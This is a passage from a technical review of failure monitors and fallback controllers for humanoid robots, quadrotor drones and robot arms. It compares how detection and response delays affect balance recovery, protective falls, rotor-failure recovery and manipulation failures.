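with the balancing controller in charge throughout. The runs differ in friction, body mass, motor behaviour and sensor noise. The scale is the reverse of the car's, so here a low value is good. It means that the controller usually brings the robot close to a standstill within 3 s.

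A network learns V from simulated runs, with 69 measurements of the body as input. Most of its training examples take little computation because they simulate only a short time and use the network's own estimate for the rest of the run. A smaller number are averages over 32 complete runs from the same state. Without these more reliable examples, the finished monitor raised alarms during normal walking.

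The network may still be badly wrong about situations that it has not seen. Feng and colleagues therefore train another network to copy its output on the same data. The two agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the difference σ between them serves as a novelty score. The monitor switches to the balancing controller when either

V > −0.2 or σ > 0.2

The monitor treats an unfamiliar state as unrecoverable until there is evidence that the controller can handle it. This is cautious, but a monitor trained only on ordinary walking would raise an alarm at almost every stumble. The training data must therefore include many states near the limit of what the controller can recover from.

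Such states are hard to collect. Placing a simulated robot in random poses can leave a foot inside the floor, and the simulator then produces meaningless forces. The robot has to reach each state by moving there. Feng and colleagues use a loop:

1. Run the balancing controller from known states, and train both networks on the results.
2. Train an "explorer" to steer the robot towards states with high uncertainty, while avoiding those that the networks confidently label as lost. It can adjust the hip joints and push the torso with up to 50 N.
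3. Start the balancing controller from the new states, and add what happens to the data.
4. Repeat until the explorer finds few new states or the planned number of rounds is over.

For the G1, 30 rounds took about six hours. Feng and colleagues tested the value network on states that followed a 100 N push lasting a full second, harsher than anything the explorer could apply. At the start, the network correctly labelled 67% of the states from which the controller could recover. After the last round it correctly labelled 89%, and in the most violent group of states the share rose from 43% to 87%. It still missed the other 11% of recoverable states. About one in 18 of the states it labelled recoverable were also wrongly labelled, and in those the monitor would give no warning unless the novelty score was high.

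### How many falls the G1 monitor prevented

Feng and colleagues then let the monitor switch controllers while the simulated robot walked. In each trial the robot received one push in a random direction, of 250 N on the torso, 150 N on the pelvis or 50 N on a foot. The push lasted for a random time up to a set maximum, and they ran 4,096 trials for each maximum. They tested a healthy walking policy and a degraded one with very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out:

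| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.10 s | 0.63% | 0.44% | 2.8% |
| Healthy | 0.20 s | 5.86% | 4.59% | 13.0% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | no push | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

When the healthy walker was pushed hardest, the monitor predicted every fall. But its warnings prevented only about a quarter of them, reducing the number of falls from about 500 to about 366.

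Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining falls mainly to the deliberately harsh simulation, which varies the robot's physical properties and adds a lot of sensor noise. They expect a real G1 to do better. Some of the pushes may also have been too strong for any alarm to help. A push of 250 N for 0.3 s would change the speed of a 35 kg robot, roughly the weight of the G1, by about 2 m/s if all of it went into forward motion. The pendulum has no time left to recover at a third of that speed. A walking robot is already in mid-step and can recover from higher speeds than the pendulum, but a push this strong may carry it out of the recoverable set before the push ends. Other falls may have followed alarms that came slightly late. The published figures do not include the moment at which each robot became unrecoverable, so these causes cannot be separated.

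The monitor raised no alarms during undisturbed walking or for pushes lasting up to 0.05 s. Under the hardest pushes, it raised an alarm in 20.2% of trials, but only 12.2% of trials would have ended in a fall without the monitor. About four in ten of these alarms were therefore unnecessary, though they did little harm if the robot just steadied itself and kept walking.

The monitor helped the degraded walker much more. It prevented 70% of the falls without a push and 57% with the hardest pushes. A policy with failing sensors probably drifts out of balance gradually, which leaves time for the balancing controller to act. But that controller took over at least once in more than 93% of the trials. Much of the gain comes from replacing a poor walking policy with a better balancing one, and a robot interrupted this often would get little work done. The monitor could suit early testing of a new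 policy, when avoiding damage matters more than finishing the task.

These fall rates all come from simulation. Feng and colleagues also ran the monitor on a real G1 without retraining it and showed it working in a video, but they did not count falls. They acknowledge that the learned values are uncalibrated, so a given value does not correspond to a known chance of falling.

### An early alarm for balancing and a late one for falling

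Feng and colleagues report an average lead time of 0.58 s under the hardest pushes. This is the time from when V reaches 0.9, which means that the balancing controller will almost certainly fail, to when the torso hits the ground. The balancing controller takes over earlier, when V rises above −0.2 and the robot can probably still be saved, so the 0.58 s does not measure the time available for recovery.

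The 0.58 s is therefore time for a protective fall. It does not measure slack, because the last recoverable moment has normally passed by then. Slack depends on how long before that moment the value crossed −0.2, which Feng and colleagues do not report.

A protective fall needs a higher alarm threshold than a balance recovery because a false alarm does more harm. A robot that steadies itself unnecessarily loses a few seconds, while one that throws itself to the ground unnecessarily causes a fall that would not have happened. The alarm for a protective fall should trigger only when balancing is unlikely to work, but early enough for the robot to get into position.

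### Falling with less damage

SafeFall, the protective system that Meng and colleagues built for the same robot, makes this choice with a small recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs. The network classifies the robot as safe or falling 50 times a second, using the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the angles and speeds of the joints. Each classification takes less than 0.5 ms. To train the network, Meng and colleagues simulated about 82,000 runs with combinations of six causes of falling: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delayed commands and errors in the robot's physical model.

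Its timing depends on which part of each recorded fall they label as falling. Labelling more of the fall gives an earlier alarm and more errors:

| Part labelled as falling | Average lead time | Stable states wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s before impact | 0.29 s | 0.04% |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.41 s | 0.06% |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.70 s | 0.16% |
| Last third of the run | 1.22 s | 4.1% |

The error rates apply to each classification, so even a low rate can produce frequent errors. At 50 classifications a second, 0.06% is one error every 33 s on average, and 4.1% is about two every second. Errors probably cluster during near-falls, so they should be less frequent in ordinary walking. The predictor gave no false alarms in controlled pushes of the real robot, but it still needs a much longer test in normal use because a single error can put the robot on the floor.

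Meng and colleagues trained the policy that controls the fall by trial and error, with penalties for hard contact, overloaded joints and excessive motor torque. The penalty for contact on the head or hands is 1,000 times that for the shins or shoulders, while the penalty for the torso and thighs is half that for the shins. The researchers did not prescribe the robot's movements. The robot usually pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first. It braces with its arms in a forward fall and turns to land on its torso in a sideways fall. Sometimes it rotates its waist by 180 degrees, which no human could do.

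In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the results were:

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Falls in which the head, hands or other protected parts hit something |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Let the joints yield with damping | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Protective policy | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The protective policy reduces contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with letting the joints yield, which any robot could do, the reduction is still large, at 59%. The policy protects the head and hands even more.

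On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured impulse, which is force added up over time, during the worst 100 ms of the fall. The protective policy lowered it by 22% compared with yielding joints. This agrees fairly well with the closest simulated measure, which dropped by 18%. The much larger reduction in simulation was for a different quantity. Meng and colleagues did not publish a matching hardware figure for peak contact force, which matters more for whether parts break.

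The protective policy also worked with a different walking style, where it halved the peak contact force compared with yielding joints. The fall predictor, however, needed retraining for that style. The system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. It has no camera input, so it cannot prepare for the edge of a stair, and falls on stairs are among the most damaging.

### Switching from balancing to a protective fall

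A robot with both kinds of fallback has to choose between them, and may have to switch as the fall develops. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) describes such a system for humanoid acrobatics. After an alarm, the system can continue the movement, abort it and return to standing, or start a protective fall.

Versions with only one fallback did worse. With only the abort, the robot fell least often, but when the abort failed, the robot landed in whatever position it had reached. These falls did the most damage, and the head hit the ground in 5.0% of trials. With only the protective fall, the head was safer, but the robot fell more often than with no monitor because every alarm triggered a fall.

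During the abort, the full system keeps predicting whether the abort will succeed, and switches to the protective fall if the chances drop. This reduced head contact to 1.6% of trials. Compared with a version that chose only once, it also more than halved the average peak force on the head in the remaining falls, without increasing the number of falls.

Tests on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, were small but covered the whole sequence. When the experimenters triggered the abort by hand in mid-movement, the robot returned to its feet in 17 of 19 trials. The protective fall shielded the head and hands in 12 of 16 trials. In 18 further trials, the system selected the response automatically. It used only the abort in ten trials and succeeded in nine. In four others, it began with the abort and then switched to the protective fall, which succeeded three times.

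## Drones: rotor failure and fast flight among obstacles

A quadrotor, the common four-rotor drone, has no safe posture to freeze in. It stays up only while its rotors balance each other, so if one stops, the fallback has to keep flying a damaged drone. The fallback must also take over quickly, because the drone starts to tip as soon as it loses that rotor's thrust.

### What happens when one rotor stops

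In a steady hover, each rotor carries about a quarter of the drone's weight. One pair of diagonally opposite rotors turns clockwise and the other pair anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel. When a rotor stops, the drone loses that quarter of its lift and begins to sink. The diagonally opposite rotor keeps pushing up, so the drone tips towards the failed rotor. As it tips, the remaining thrust points increasingly sideways, and the drone loses height faster. The drone also starts to yaw, or spin about its vertical axis, because two rotors now turn one way and only one turns the other.

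Three rotors are too few to control height, tilt and yaw independently, so the controller usually gives up yaw. It slows the rotor opposite the failed one almost to a stop, which removes most of the tipping force, and speeds up the other two to carry the weight. Those two turn in the same direction, so the drone spins faster until air resistance balances their torque. Sun, Baert and colleagues (2020) describe this state as relaxed hovering in *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure*. The drone spins around an average thrust direction while its centre stays in place, and the controller can still steer by tilting that direction slightly.

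Delay matters because the tipping rotation is hard to stop. Rotors can only push upwards, and the one that could have lifted the low corner has failed. The fallback can stop adding to the rotation but cannot brake it directly. Sun and colleagues instead use the yaw spin, which gradually turns the tipping rotation into rotation about another axis, where the two neighbouring rotors can brake it.

A constant angular acceleration α gives a rough idea of how fast the tilt grows:

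tilt = ½αt²

With an assumed α of 20 rad/s², the drone tilts by about 0.5° in 0.028 s, 19° in 0.184 s and 37° in 0.253 s. At 0.253 s it is rotating at 290° per second, so it would turn another 29° in the next tenth of a second even if the acceleration stopped at once.

Real drones can tip faster than this. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (Ke, Cai and Quan, 2022) lists the mass, arm length and inertia of a 0.72 kg test drone. With these values, losing one rotor in hover would give the drone an initial angular acceleration of about 39 rad/s². As the normal controller reacts to the tilt, it slows the opposite rotor, which reduces the acceleration.

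### Detecting a stopped motor or a lost propeller

The three delays in the tilt example come from simulations by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*. The team built separate detectors for different faults and phases of flight.

A stopped motor is easy to detect. The electronics that drive each motor report its speed, and the detector divides this by the speed the controller commanded. If the ratio falls to 0.2 or below, the detector declares a failure. The signal changes so much that a few readings are enough, as the delay bound for change detection predicts.

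A lost propeller takes longer to detect because the motor keeps turning, so the detector has to infer the loss from the drone's motion. It calculates how much thrust the four rotors should produce at their measured speeds, compares this with the measured acceleration and rotation, and identifies which rotor accounts for the difference. The alarm goes off when one rotor's missing thrust exceeds 80% of that rotor's maximum thrust. A rotor normally produces much less than that in hover, so the alarm probably can't go off until the controller speeds up the bare motor to correct the tilt. Filtering noise from the motion measurements adds further delay.

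Zhou and colleagues compared these detectors with an earlier method that estimates both kinds of fault in the same way. The code for that method was not public, so they rebuilt its detector and connected it to their own flight controller. The two systems therefore used the same fallback and differed mainly in how soon it took over. In the main test, a simulated drone flew a figure of eight at 2 m/s, with 20 flights per group:

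| Fault | Detector | Detection delay | Tilt by then if α = 20 rad/s² | Flights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor stops | Motor speed | 0.028 s | 0.5° | 100% |
| Propeller lost | Thrust loss | 0.184 s | 19° | 90% |
| Motor stops | Earlier method | 0.225 s | 29° | 70% |
| Propeller lost | Earlier method | 0.253 s | 37° | 60% |

Neither system missed a failure or gave a false alarm, so both would get the same accuracy score. The recovery rate falls steadily as the delay grows, which suggests that the time budget in many of these flights was not much more than 0.2 s. With only 20 flights per group, chance may explain part of the gap between 90% and 60%, but a time budget would produce recovery rates in this order.

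In hover, both systems recovered every flight, even though the earlier method took 0.207 s to detect a stopped motor and 0.216 s to detect a lost propeller. A hovering drone starts out level and almost still, but one following a curve may already be tilted in the direction the failure tips it, so it probably has less time to recover.

The response delay adds to these figures. Zhou's controller computes its commands in 1.9 ms on average and 3.2 ms at most, which hardly matters. The motors take longer, with a rotor in Ke's drone needing 25 ms to complete about 63% of a change in thrust.

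### Less time at take-off

A drone can lose a few metres of height while it recovers, so it may be able to recover from a given tilt and rotation at 20 m but not at 0.3 m, just after take-off. A rotor failure may also tip the drone faster during take-off than in hover. The rotors produce more thrust than the drone's weight to make it climb, so losing one creates a larger imbalance.

Zhou and colleagues built a third detector for take-off. In a normal vertical take-off, all four rotors push equally and the drone hardly moves sideways. If its sideways or angular acceleration passes a threshold, the detector uses the direction of that acceleration to identify the failed rotor. This method would work poorly during the rest of the flight because a drone accelerates sideways throughout a turn.

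The take-off detector took 0.020 s to detect a fault in simulation, and the drone recovered without dropping below its starting level. With the earlier method, detection took 0.195 s for a lost propeller and 0.190 s for a stopped motor, and the drone crashed both times. Its lowest recorded position was about 9 m below the starting level, so it evidently fell through the simulated ground. Zhou and colleagues report one outcome for each fault rather than a success rate, so the test shows that a delay of 0.19 s can be too long at take-off, but not how often it is.

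### Rotor failure in real flight

The results above all come from simulation. In a test on a real drone, an experimenter jammed a motor by hitting its propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered 1 m above the ground. Detection took at most 27 ms, because the motor was still following its commands 27 ms before the detector responded. This agrees well with the 28 ms found in simulation. The drone dropped to 0.45 m, then climbed back to 1 m while spinning at 11 rad/s, or nearly two turns per second.

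The drone lost 0.55 m of height in this flight even though detection was almost immediate. With the same detector and fallback, a drone hovering at 0.5 m would have hit the ground.

Zhou and colleagues also used software to stop a motor in two real figure-of-eight flights at 1 m/s, half the speed of the simulated flights. The drone strayed from its path by at most 0.34 m. In another real flight, the drone kept following a figure of eight after losing a propeller, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how long detection took. They therefore give no real-flight figures to compare with the longer detection delay for a lost propeller or the recovery rates in the table.

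### Controllers that know about the failure at once

Many studies of rotor failure leave out detection. In *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control*, Nan, Sun and colleagues (2021) triggered each failure by software, and the same trigger signalled to the controller which rotor had stopped. They considered detection a separate problem for which fast methods already existed. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) also assume a reliable detector and an instant switch to flying on three rotors.

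Researchers have good reasons to announce the failure to the controller. Flying with three rotors is a hard control problem in itself, and a failure at the same point in every test lets them compare controllers fairly. But the results then describe a robot with no detection delay. Al Lawati and Akhtar prove that a drone on its path, with a suitable orientation, stays there despite a failed rotor. With a delay of 0.2 s, the drone would drift off the path before their controller took over. Their proof of convergence covers only states near the path, so the controller might not bring the drone back if it had drifted too far.

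The response delay remains even when the controller is told that a rotor has failed. Nan's controller repeatedly predicts the next second of flight and chooses the best rotor thrusts for it. Each calculation takes 6.4 ms on average, but the response delay depends on the first one after a failure, which takes about 26 ms because the solver has to restart with the dead rotor's thrust fixed at zero. In the example with an angular acceleration of 20 rad/s², those 26 ms add about 1° of tilt if the alarm came after 28 ms, and about 6° if it came after 184 ms.

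### Recovering from almost any attitude

A fallback that can recover from more states gives the detector more time. Sun and colleagues designed one for a drone that is already upside down and spinning fast when the fallback starts, which they expect when detection is slow or the wind is strong.

Their controller turns the drone upright before it tries to regain height. As the tilt grows from 30° to 70°, it reduces the total commanded thrust, because thrust does not hold up a drone that is on its side or upside down. It also predicts, 0.1 s ahead, the rotation that the remaining rotors cannot brake directly, and chooses thrusts that keep that rotation small. In one simulated case, a drone that was almost upside down and had 17.3 rad/s of this rotation was upright again after about 0.7 s. The same controller without the prediction took about 2 s.

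They then simulated 200 failures at a height of 50 m and a forward speed of 10 m/s, with random orientations and rotation speeds. The full controller recovered all 200 flights, while the version without the prediction lost 4 and an older controller lost 67.

The drone loses height while it recovers. In 95% of the simulated flights it fell less than 10 m, but in one it fell more than 30 m. In real tests, Sun and colleagues removed a rotor and threw the drone into the air by hand. It recovered in 46 of 65 throws, or 71%. The hardest throws began upside down with a lot of rotation that the rotors could not slow. Recovering from such a start can take about 10 m, and the laboratory had only 6 m of usable height.

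With Nan's controller, the drone needed much less height to recover in real tests, though these were single demonstrations. In one test, a rotor failed while the drone was upside down at the top of a flip. The controller first used one of the remaining rotors to continue the flip, the quickest way back to upright, and the drone recovered within 2 s, losing only 0.9 m. In another, the rotor failed during a racing manoeuvre, at more than 7.5 m/s and a tilt of almost 90°, and recovery took 3 s. In simulation, the controller recovered from all 200 random orientations, compared with 85 for an older controller. But the simulated drones started with no rotation, unlike a drone that has been tipping over for a quarter of a second before the alarm.

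With such a fallback, the deadline depends mainly on height. At 50 m, a delay of a few tenths of a second may hardly matter, but during take-off or indoors it could cause a crash. A drone that has to drop 10 m to recover is also dangerous to people below it.

### Control without detection

Passive fault-tolerant control does not need to detect a rotor failure, because the same controller flies the drone before and after it. Ke and colleagues treat lost thrust as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. Their controller compares the force and torque it commanded with those estimated from the drone's motion, and adds the shortfall to its next command.

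The controller also prioritizes tilt, then total thrust, then yaw when the rotors cannot deliver all three. The weights in the flight tests were 20, 1 and 0.01, respectively. When a rotor stops, the controller therefore gives up yaw without switching modes.

In outdoor tests, a hovering drone recovered from the loss of one rotor and kept flying with up to three rotors stopped. Ke and colleagues suggest using the method as a "Plan B" when information about the fault is wrong or arrives too late.

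The method still has a delay because the controller must filter noise out of its estimate of the shortfall before using it. In the basic version, losing a rotor also makes one of the three main corrections four times slower, because the controller keeps assigning part of the thrust to the dead rotor. With two rotors gone, one correction may be lost entirely, so Ke and colleagues add another feedback loop for those cases.

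The controller cannot recover the drone when either of two particular pairs of neighbouring rotors stops, because its attempt to correct the tilt also slows the yaw spin that the drone needs to stay stable. Drones with conventional passive controllers also tend to fly less well, because one design has to suit both the healthy and the damaged drone.

Take-off is difficult for this approach too. Zhou and colleagues ran Ke's method in their simulated take-off tests, and the drone crashed after both kinds of failure. This is not strong evidence about how well the method could work with different settings, because a rival group ran the comparison and Ke's own tests began in hover. The crashes do fit the physics, since a gradual correction needs height to work.

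### An alarm that stayed silent in the forest

A drone's sensors directly measure the effects of a rotor failure, but an obstacle that the flight policy handles badly may cause no unusual reading before the impact. In November 2026, Lee (2026, *Aero-VPA*) tested a novelty detector in both situations on a simulated drone that a learned policy flew between waypoints in a forest.

A neural network called the encoder turns each camera and depth image into a code of 256 numbers. The five smaller networks of an ensemble then each predict the code 0.1 s ahead, and their disagreement serves as the novelty score:

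score = √(average of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²) / (γ√256)

Here zᵢ is the prediction of network i, z̄ is the average of the five predictions, and γ is the typical spread of the codes in training. A moderately high score slows the drone down. A score above a second threshold triggers the fallback, in which the drone brakes and hovers. Lee set this threshold to allow about one false alarm every 20 minutes of flight.

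Lee recorded detailed traces of 36 missions. The drone completed 6 of them, hit a tree in 25 and hit the ground in 2. The other 3 ended early without a crash. The fallback was never active in the last second before any of the 27 crashes.

These crashes were slow, with a median speed of 0.95 m/s. The simulated drone takes 0.24 s to begin responding to a new speed command and then approaches the new speed with a lag of 0.5 s. If both count as reaction time, the stopping distance at speed v is roughly

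0.74v + 3v²/(4 × 5)

where 5 m/s² is the peak deceleration of the braking manoeuvre. At 0.95 m/s this gives 0.84 m, so braking has to start about 0.9 s before impact. An alarm that came slightly too late would have left the fallback active at the moment of the crash, and that never happened. The depth camera has a range of 10 m, so a drone flying at the policy's average speed of 1.24 m/s has about 7 s to detect an unobstructed tree straight ahead. It has less for a tree that other trunks hide or that stands outside the camera's view, as 12 of the 25 trees did at the moment of collision. Even so, a faster computer would not have helped a detector whose score stayed below the threshold.

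### Why the networks can agree and be wrong

Lee points out a weakness in the design, which is that all five networks receive the same code from the same encoder. Suppose the encoder was not trained on images of wire fences and gives an image of one the same code as an open clearing. The networks then make the same predictions as they would for the clearing, and the score is just as low. Adding more networks after the encoder would not help, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguishes the fence from the clearing.

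Lee does not show that this caused the crashes, and it may not have. The test forests were new, but they came from the same generator as the training forests, with no deliberate change in appearance, so tree trunks were familiar to the system. As the policy flew the drone into a trunk, the five networks may have correctly agreed that the trunk would look slightly larger a tenth of a second later.

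Lee found direct evidence that the policy relied too little on its camera images. The test took recorded moments from expert flights and replaced one of the policy's inputs with the same input from another moment. Replacing the image changed the commanded speed by a median of only 0.02 m/s, while replacing the policy's own last command changed it by 0.96 m/s. The policy had largely learned to repeat its last command, which works well on smooth expert flights but does not steer around trees. It responded more to images in situations it had reached by its own flying, but still not reliably enough. A detector of unfamiliar scenes is not designed to catch this kind of failure.

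The strict threshold may also have contributed. Lee does not report how well the score separates moments before a crash from ordinary flight, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught some of the crashes.

A simpler safeguard worked much better. Lee added a shield that remembers the obstacles the depth camera has measured in the last 15 s and limits the drone's speed towards them. It relies on how close an obstacle is rather than how familiar the scene looks. Across 180 missions with the same policy, the shield cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised successes from 21.1% to 52.2%. It also slowed the drone's progress, so 23.3% of missions ran out of time, up from 2.8%. Lee had revised the shield after trials on 36 of these missions, but the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%.

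Faster flight would leave much less time. At 5 m/s the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 7.5 m, so a tree that comes into view at 10 m leaves roughly half a second for detection. At 7 m/s, the highest speed limit in the expert flights used for training, the drone needs about 12.5 m to stop. It would hit the tree even if the alarm went off the moment the tree came into range, unless the planner had already kept a path around it open.

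## Robot arms: measuring the last useful moment by replaying failures

The time limits for cars, walking robots and drones came from equations of motion. No simple enough equation exists for a robot arm that handles loose objects, because the outcome depends on friction, how the gripper touches the object and what the policy does next. Shangguan and colleagues point out that a robot cannot reliably identify these contact properties while it works.

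Researchers can measure the last recoverable moment by replaying failures. They return to an earlier point in a failed run, intervene, and see whether the run still fails. By repeating this from different points, they find how late an intervention can still prevent the failure. A simulator makes this practical because it can save the complete state of the robot and its surroundings and restore it exactly.

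### Four definitions of "too late"

Several studies from 2026 use this method with different interventions. Shangguan and colleagues trigger an emergency stop. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, have the policy rewrite the rest of its current plan. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues either let the policy carry on or run a short scripted recovery. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, only let the policy carry on. Their definitions of the last useful moment also differ:

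| Study | Intervention | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Shangguan and colleagues | Emergency stop | After the last time step at which a stop keeps the object on its tray |
| Liu and colleagues | New plan from the same policy | Once none of the tested ways of rewriting the plan restores success |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Carry on, or scripted recovery | After the last checkpoint with at least a 50% chance of success |
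| Rogers and colleagues | Carry on | Once the chance of success stays at or below 10% |

Suppose a run has a 60% chance of success at step 40, 30% at step 60 and 5% at step 80. With a 50% criterion, the last recoverable checkpoint is step 40, and with a 10% criterion, it is step 60. An alarm at step 50 would therefore be too late under the 50% criterion but in time under the 10% criterion.

A better fallback might still work later, so none of these studies locates the edge of the viability kernel.

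### A loose object on a fast tray

Shangguan and colleagues carried loose objects at top speed on a flat tray fitted to a UR5, a common six-joint industrial arm. A run counts as a success if the object stays on the tray, even if it slides. A run fails when the motion is too fast for the friction between that object and that tray. There is no separate fault, so the time budget starts when the arm begins to move.

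To find the last useful stop, they use a binary search:

1. Replay the failed run and trigger an emergency stop halfway between the start and the drop.
2. If the object stays on the tray, try a later stop. If it falls, try an earlier one.
3. Keep halving the interval until a stop at one time step saves the object and a stop one step later does not.

A run of 200 time steps needs about eight replays instead of the 200 needed to test every step. Shangguan and colleagues applied the method to simulated motions and to a real arm, where someone had to put the object back and repeat the motion for each trial stop. They collected 5,775 simulated runs and 254 real ones. The other three studies measured the last useful moment only in simulation.

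The monitor, PREFAIL, uses two cameras to track how the object moves relative to the tray. It combines this motion with the arm's joint angles and speeds and its own recent risk estimates. In training, the target risk rises smoothly from the start of a failed run, reaching 0.5 at the last useful stop and 1 at the drop. The alarm goes off when the estimated risk reaches 0.5.

Shangguan and colleagues also report a timeliness ratio:

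timeliness ratio = time of the alarm / time of the last useful stop

Both times start with the motion, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the alarm came halfway to the deadline. The table compares the existing novelty detectors with the version of PREFAIL that had the highest precision in each setting:

| Monitor | Setting | Precision | Recall | Timeliness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detectors | Simulation | 0.37 to 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
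| PREFAIL | Simulation | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Novelty detectors | Real arm | 0.48 to 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| PREFAIL | Real arm | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.93 |

On the real arm, as in simulation, the novelty detectors raised alarms early, but they did so on nearly every run. A timer that stopped the arm shortly after each motion began would have scored about the same.

PREFAIL had a large advantage in this comparison. It learned from failed runs labelled with the last useful stop, while the novelty detectors are designed to work without any examples of failure. The test runs also came from the same collection as the training runs. The results show that a monitor can learn this deadline from labelled failures of the same kind, but not how well it would perform on an unfamiliar task.

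Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm after the last useful stop as a false alarm, not a missed failure. Late alarms therefore lower precision but leave recall unchanged, so a monitor could have a recall of 1.00 and still be too late for some failures.

### How close to the deadline an alarm should come

Shangguan and colleagues treat a timeliness ratio of 1 as ideal because stopping earlier than necessary wastes time, whereas some other measures reward the earliest alarm. But a ratio of 1 leaves no time for the response. If the last useful stop comes 0.7 s into the motion, a ratio of 0.92 puts the alarm 56 ms before it. The measured deadline already allows for the arm's braking time, but finding the object's outline in the camera images and running the network must fit into those 56 ms. The real cameras record 30 frames per second, so one frame takes 33 ms.

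A variant of PREFAIL shows the risk of timing alarms too close to the last useful stop. Shangguan and colleagues trained it only to classify each moment as before or after that point, without the smoothly rising risk value. Its timeliness ratio was 0.99, but its precision fell to 0.57. Some of its alarms probably came just after the deadline and so counted as false, but the published scores do not separate these from alarms on successful runs.

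An arm can also respond gradually. In a trial on the real arm, Shangguan and colleagues reduced its speed as the estimated risk rose, from full speed at a risk of 0 to the minimum at 0.5. The original motion would have taken 1.2 s but dropped the object after about 0.86 s. With speed control, the arm finished in 1.3 s without dropping it. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 s. This is a single example, but it suggests that slowing down is a less disruptive response to uncertain warnings than a full stop, because a false alarm delays the arm by only a fraction of a second.

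### Five-second plans

Many learned policies output a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, which the robot carries out before the policy receives new camera images. The policy in the CheckVLA experiments controls a simulated arm on a wheeled base in a kitchen. Each chunk contains 50 actions at 10 per second, so the robot moves for 5 s without new images. If a cup slips out of the gripper after 1 s, the arm continues the planned actions without it for the remaining 4 s.

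CheckVLA monitors the camera images while the chunk runs. A separate network, the world model, predicts what the cameras should show after the planned actions. Another network checks for mismatches that persist or grow, and raises an alarm when its risk score passes a conformal threshold. The policy then computes a new plan, which takes about 0.3 s. The robot keeps following the old plan during that time, so the new plan can change only the later actions.

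Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot in 1,080 runs by pushing it or an object, shifting its joints briefly, or moving an object. They measured two quantities for the runs that would fail without help. Timely recall is the share in which

fault onset ≤ alarm, and alarm + response delay < last useful moment

Effective lead is the time left over:

effective lead = last useful moment − alarm − response delay

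This is the slack when the fallback is one of the tested ways of rewriting the plan. The published medians cover only timely alarms, so they exclude every case with negative slack.

Liu and colleagues set each monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful runs:

| Basis of the alarm | Timely recall | Median effective lead | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images and planned actions (CheckVLA) | 77.9% | 1.32 s | 47.6% |
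| Camera images alone | 48.6% | 0.61 s | 35.2% |
| Camera images and mismatched actions | 37.9% | 0.42 s | 31.0% |
| The policy's internal activations when it makes a plan | 68.6% | 1.00 s | 43.7% |

The monitor that uses only camera images is the closest to an ordinary novelty detector, and it detected fewer than half of the failures in time. This is probably because the view changes a lot whenever the arm moves. Without the planned actions as input, a monitor has to allow for these changes, so a slip must grow larger before it can be distinguished from them. Adding the planned actions accounts for much of this normal variation, which has the same effect as reducing the noise in a sensor signal.

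The monitor based on the policy's activations gets new evidence only when the policy makes a new plan. It still detected 68.6% of the failures in time, so many of these disturbances probably left a few seconds to recover. Updating its score with every camera image raised that share to 73.1%, but a real robot could not do this, because an update could take 0.34 s and a new image arrives every 0.1 s.

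A timely alarm does not guarantee recovery, because a given repair may fail even before the last useful moment, when every tested repair stops working. Although 77.9% of alarms were timely, a single new plan rescued just 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed. Among runs that would have succeeded without the new plan, it caused 2.8% to fail. Repeated alarms and repairs helped further, and overall success after a disturbance rose to 47.6%, compared with 28.6% for a robot that ignored the alarms and kept to its original schedule.

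Some of the benefit of any alarm comes from planning more often. To separate this from the benefit of good timing, Liu and colleagues also had the robot replan at fixed intervals, with about the same number of plans per run. On ordinary tasks without added disturbances, it succeeded 27.6% of the time. Using alarms to choose when to replan, with the simplest version of the repair, raised this to 31.5%, so good timing added about four percentage points. Improving the repair and the robot's memory of completed steps added another 4.6 points, bringing the full system to 36.1%.

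### What each tenth of a second costs

Liu and colleagues then varied the response delay. Every trial restarted from the same saved moments, at which the alarm had just gone off, so the detection delay stayed the same:

| Response delay | Success with a new plan | Success when waiting for the next chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% | 34.0% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% | 34.0% |
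| 1.0 s | 31.4% | 34.0% |

Each extra tenth of a second of detection delay lowers the success rate by two to three percentage points. The decline is gradual even if each run has a sharp deadline for recovery, because the deadlines fall at different times and more of them pass as the delay grows.

With a delay of 1 s, replanning in response to the alarm succeeded less often than waiting for the next regular plan. If the success rate falls linearly between the last two delays, the two options are equally successful at about 0.9 s. By then, the new plan is based on an outdated view of the scene and can replace fewer of the remaining actions. The comparison may slightly favour waiting, because it holds the success rate for waiting at 34.0% even though a slower policy would also take longer to make its regular plans.

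This experiment is the most direct evidence among the replay studies that delay itself causes failures, because only the response time changes while the robot, the disturbance and the alarm stay the same. However, it was run entirely in simulation, where the delay is a fixed number of steps and the motors add no lag.

### Easier to detect, harder to repair

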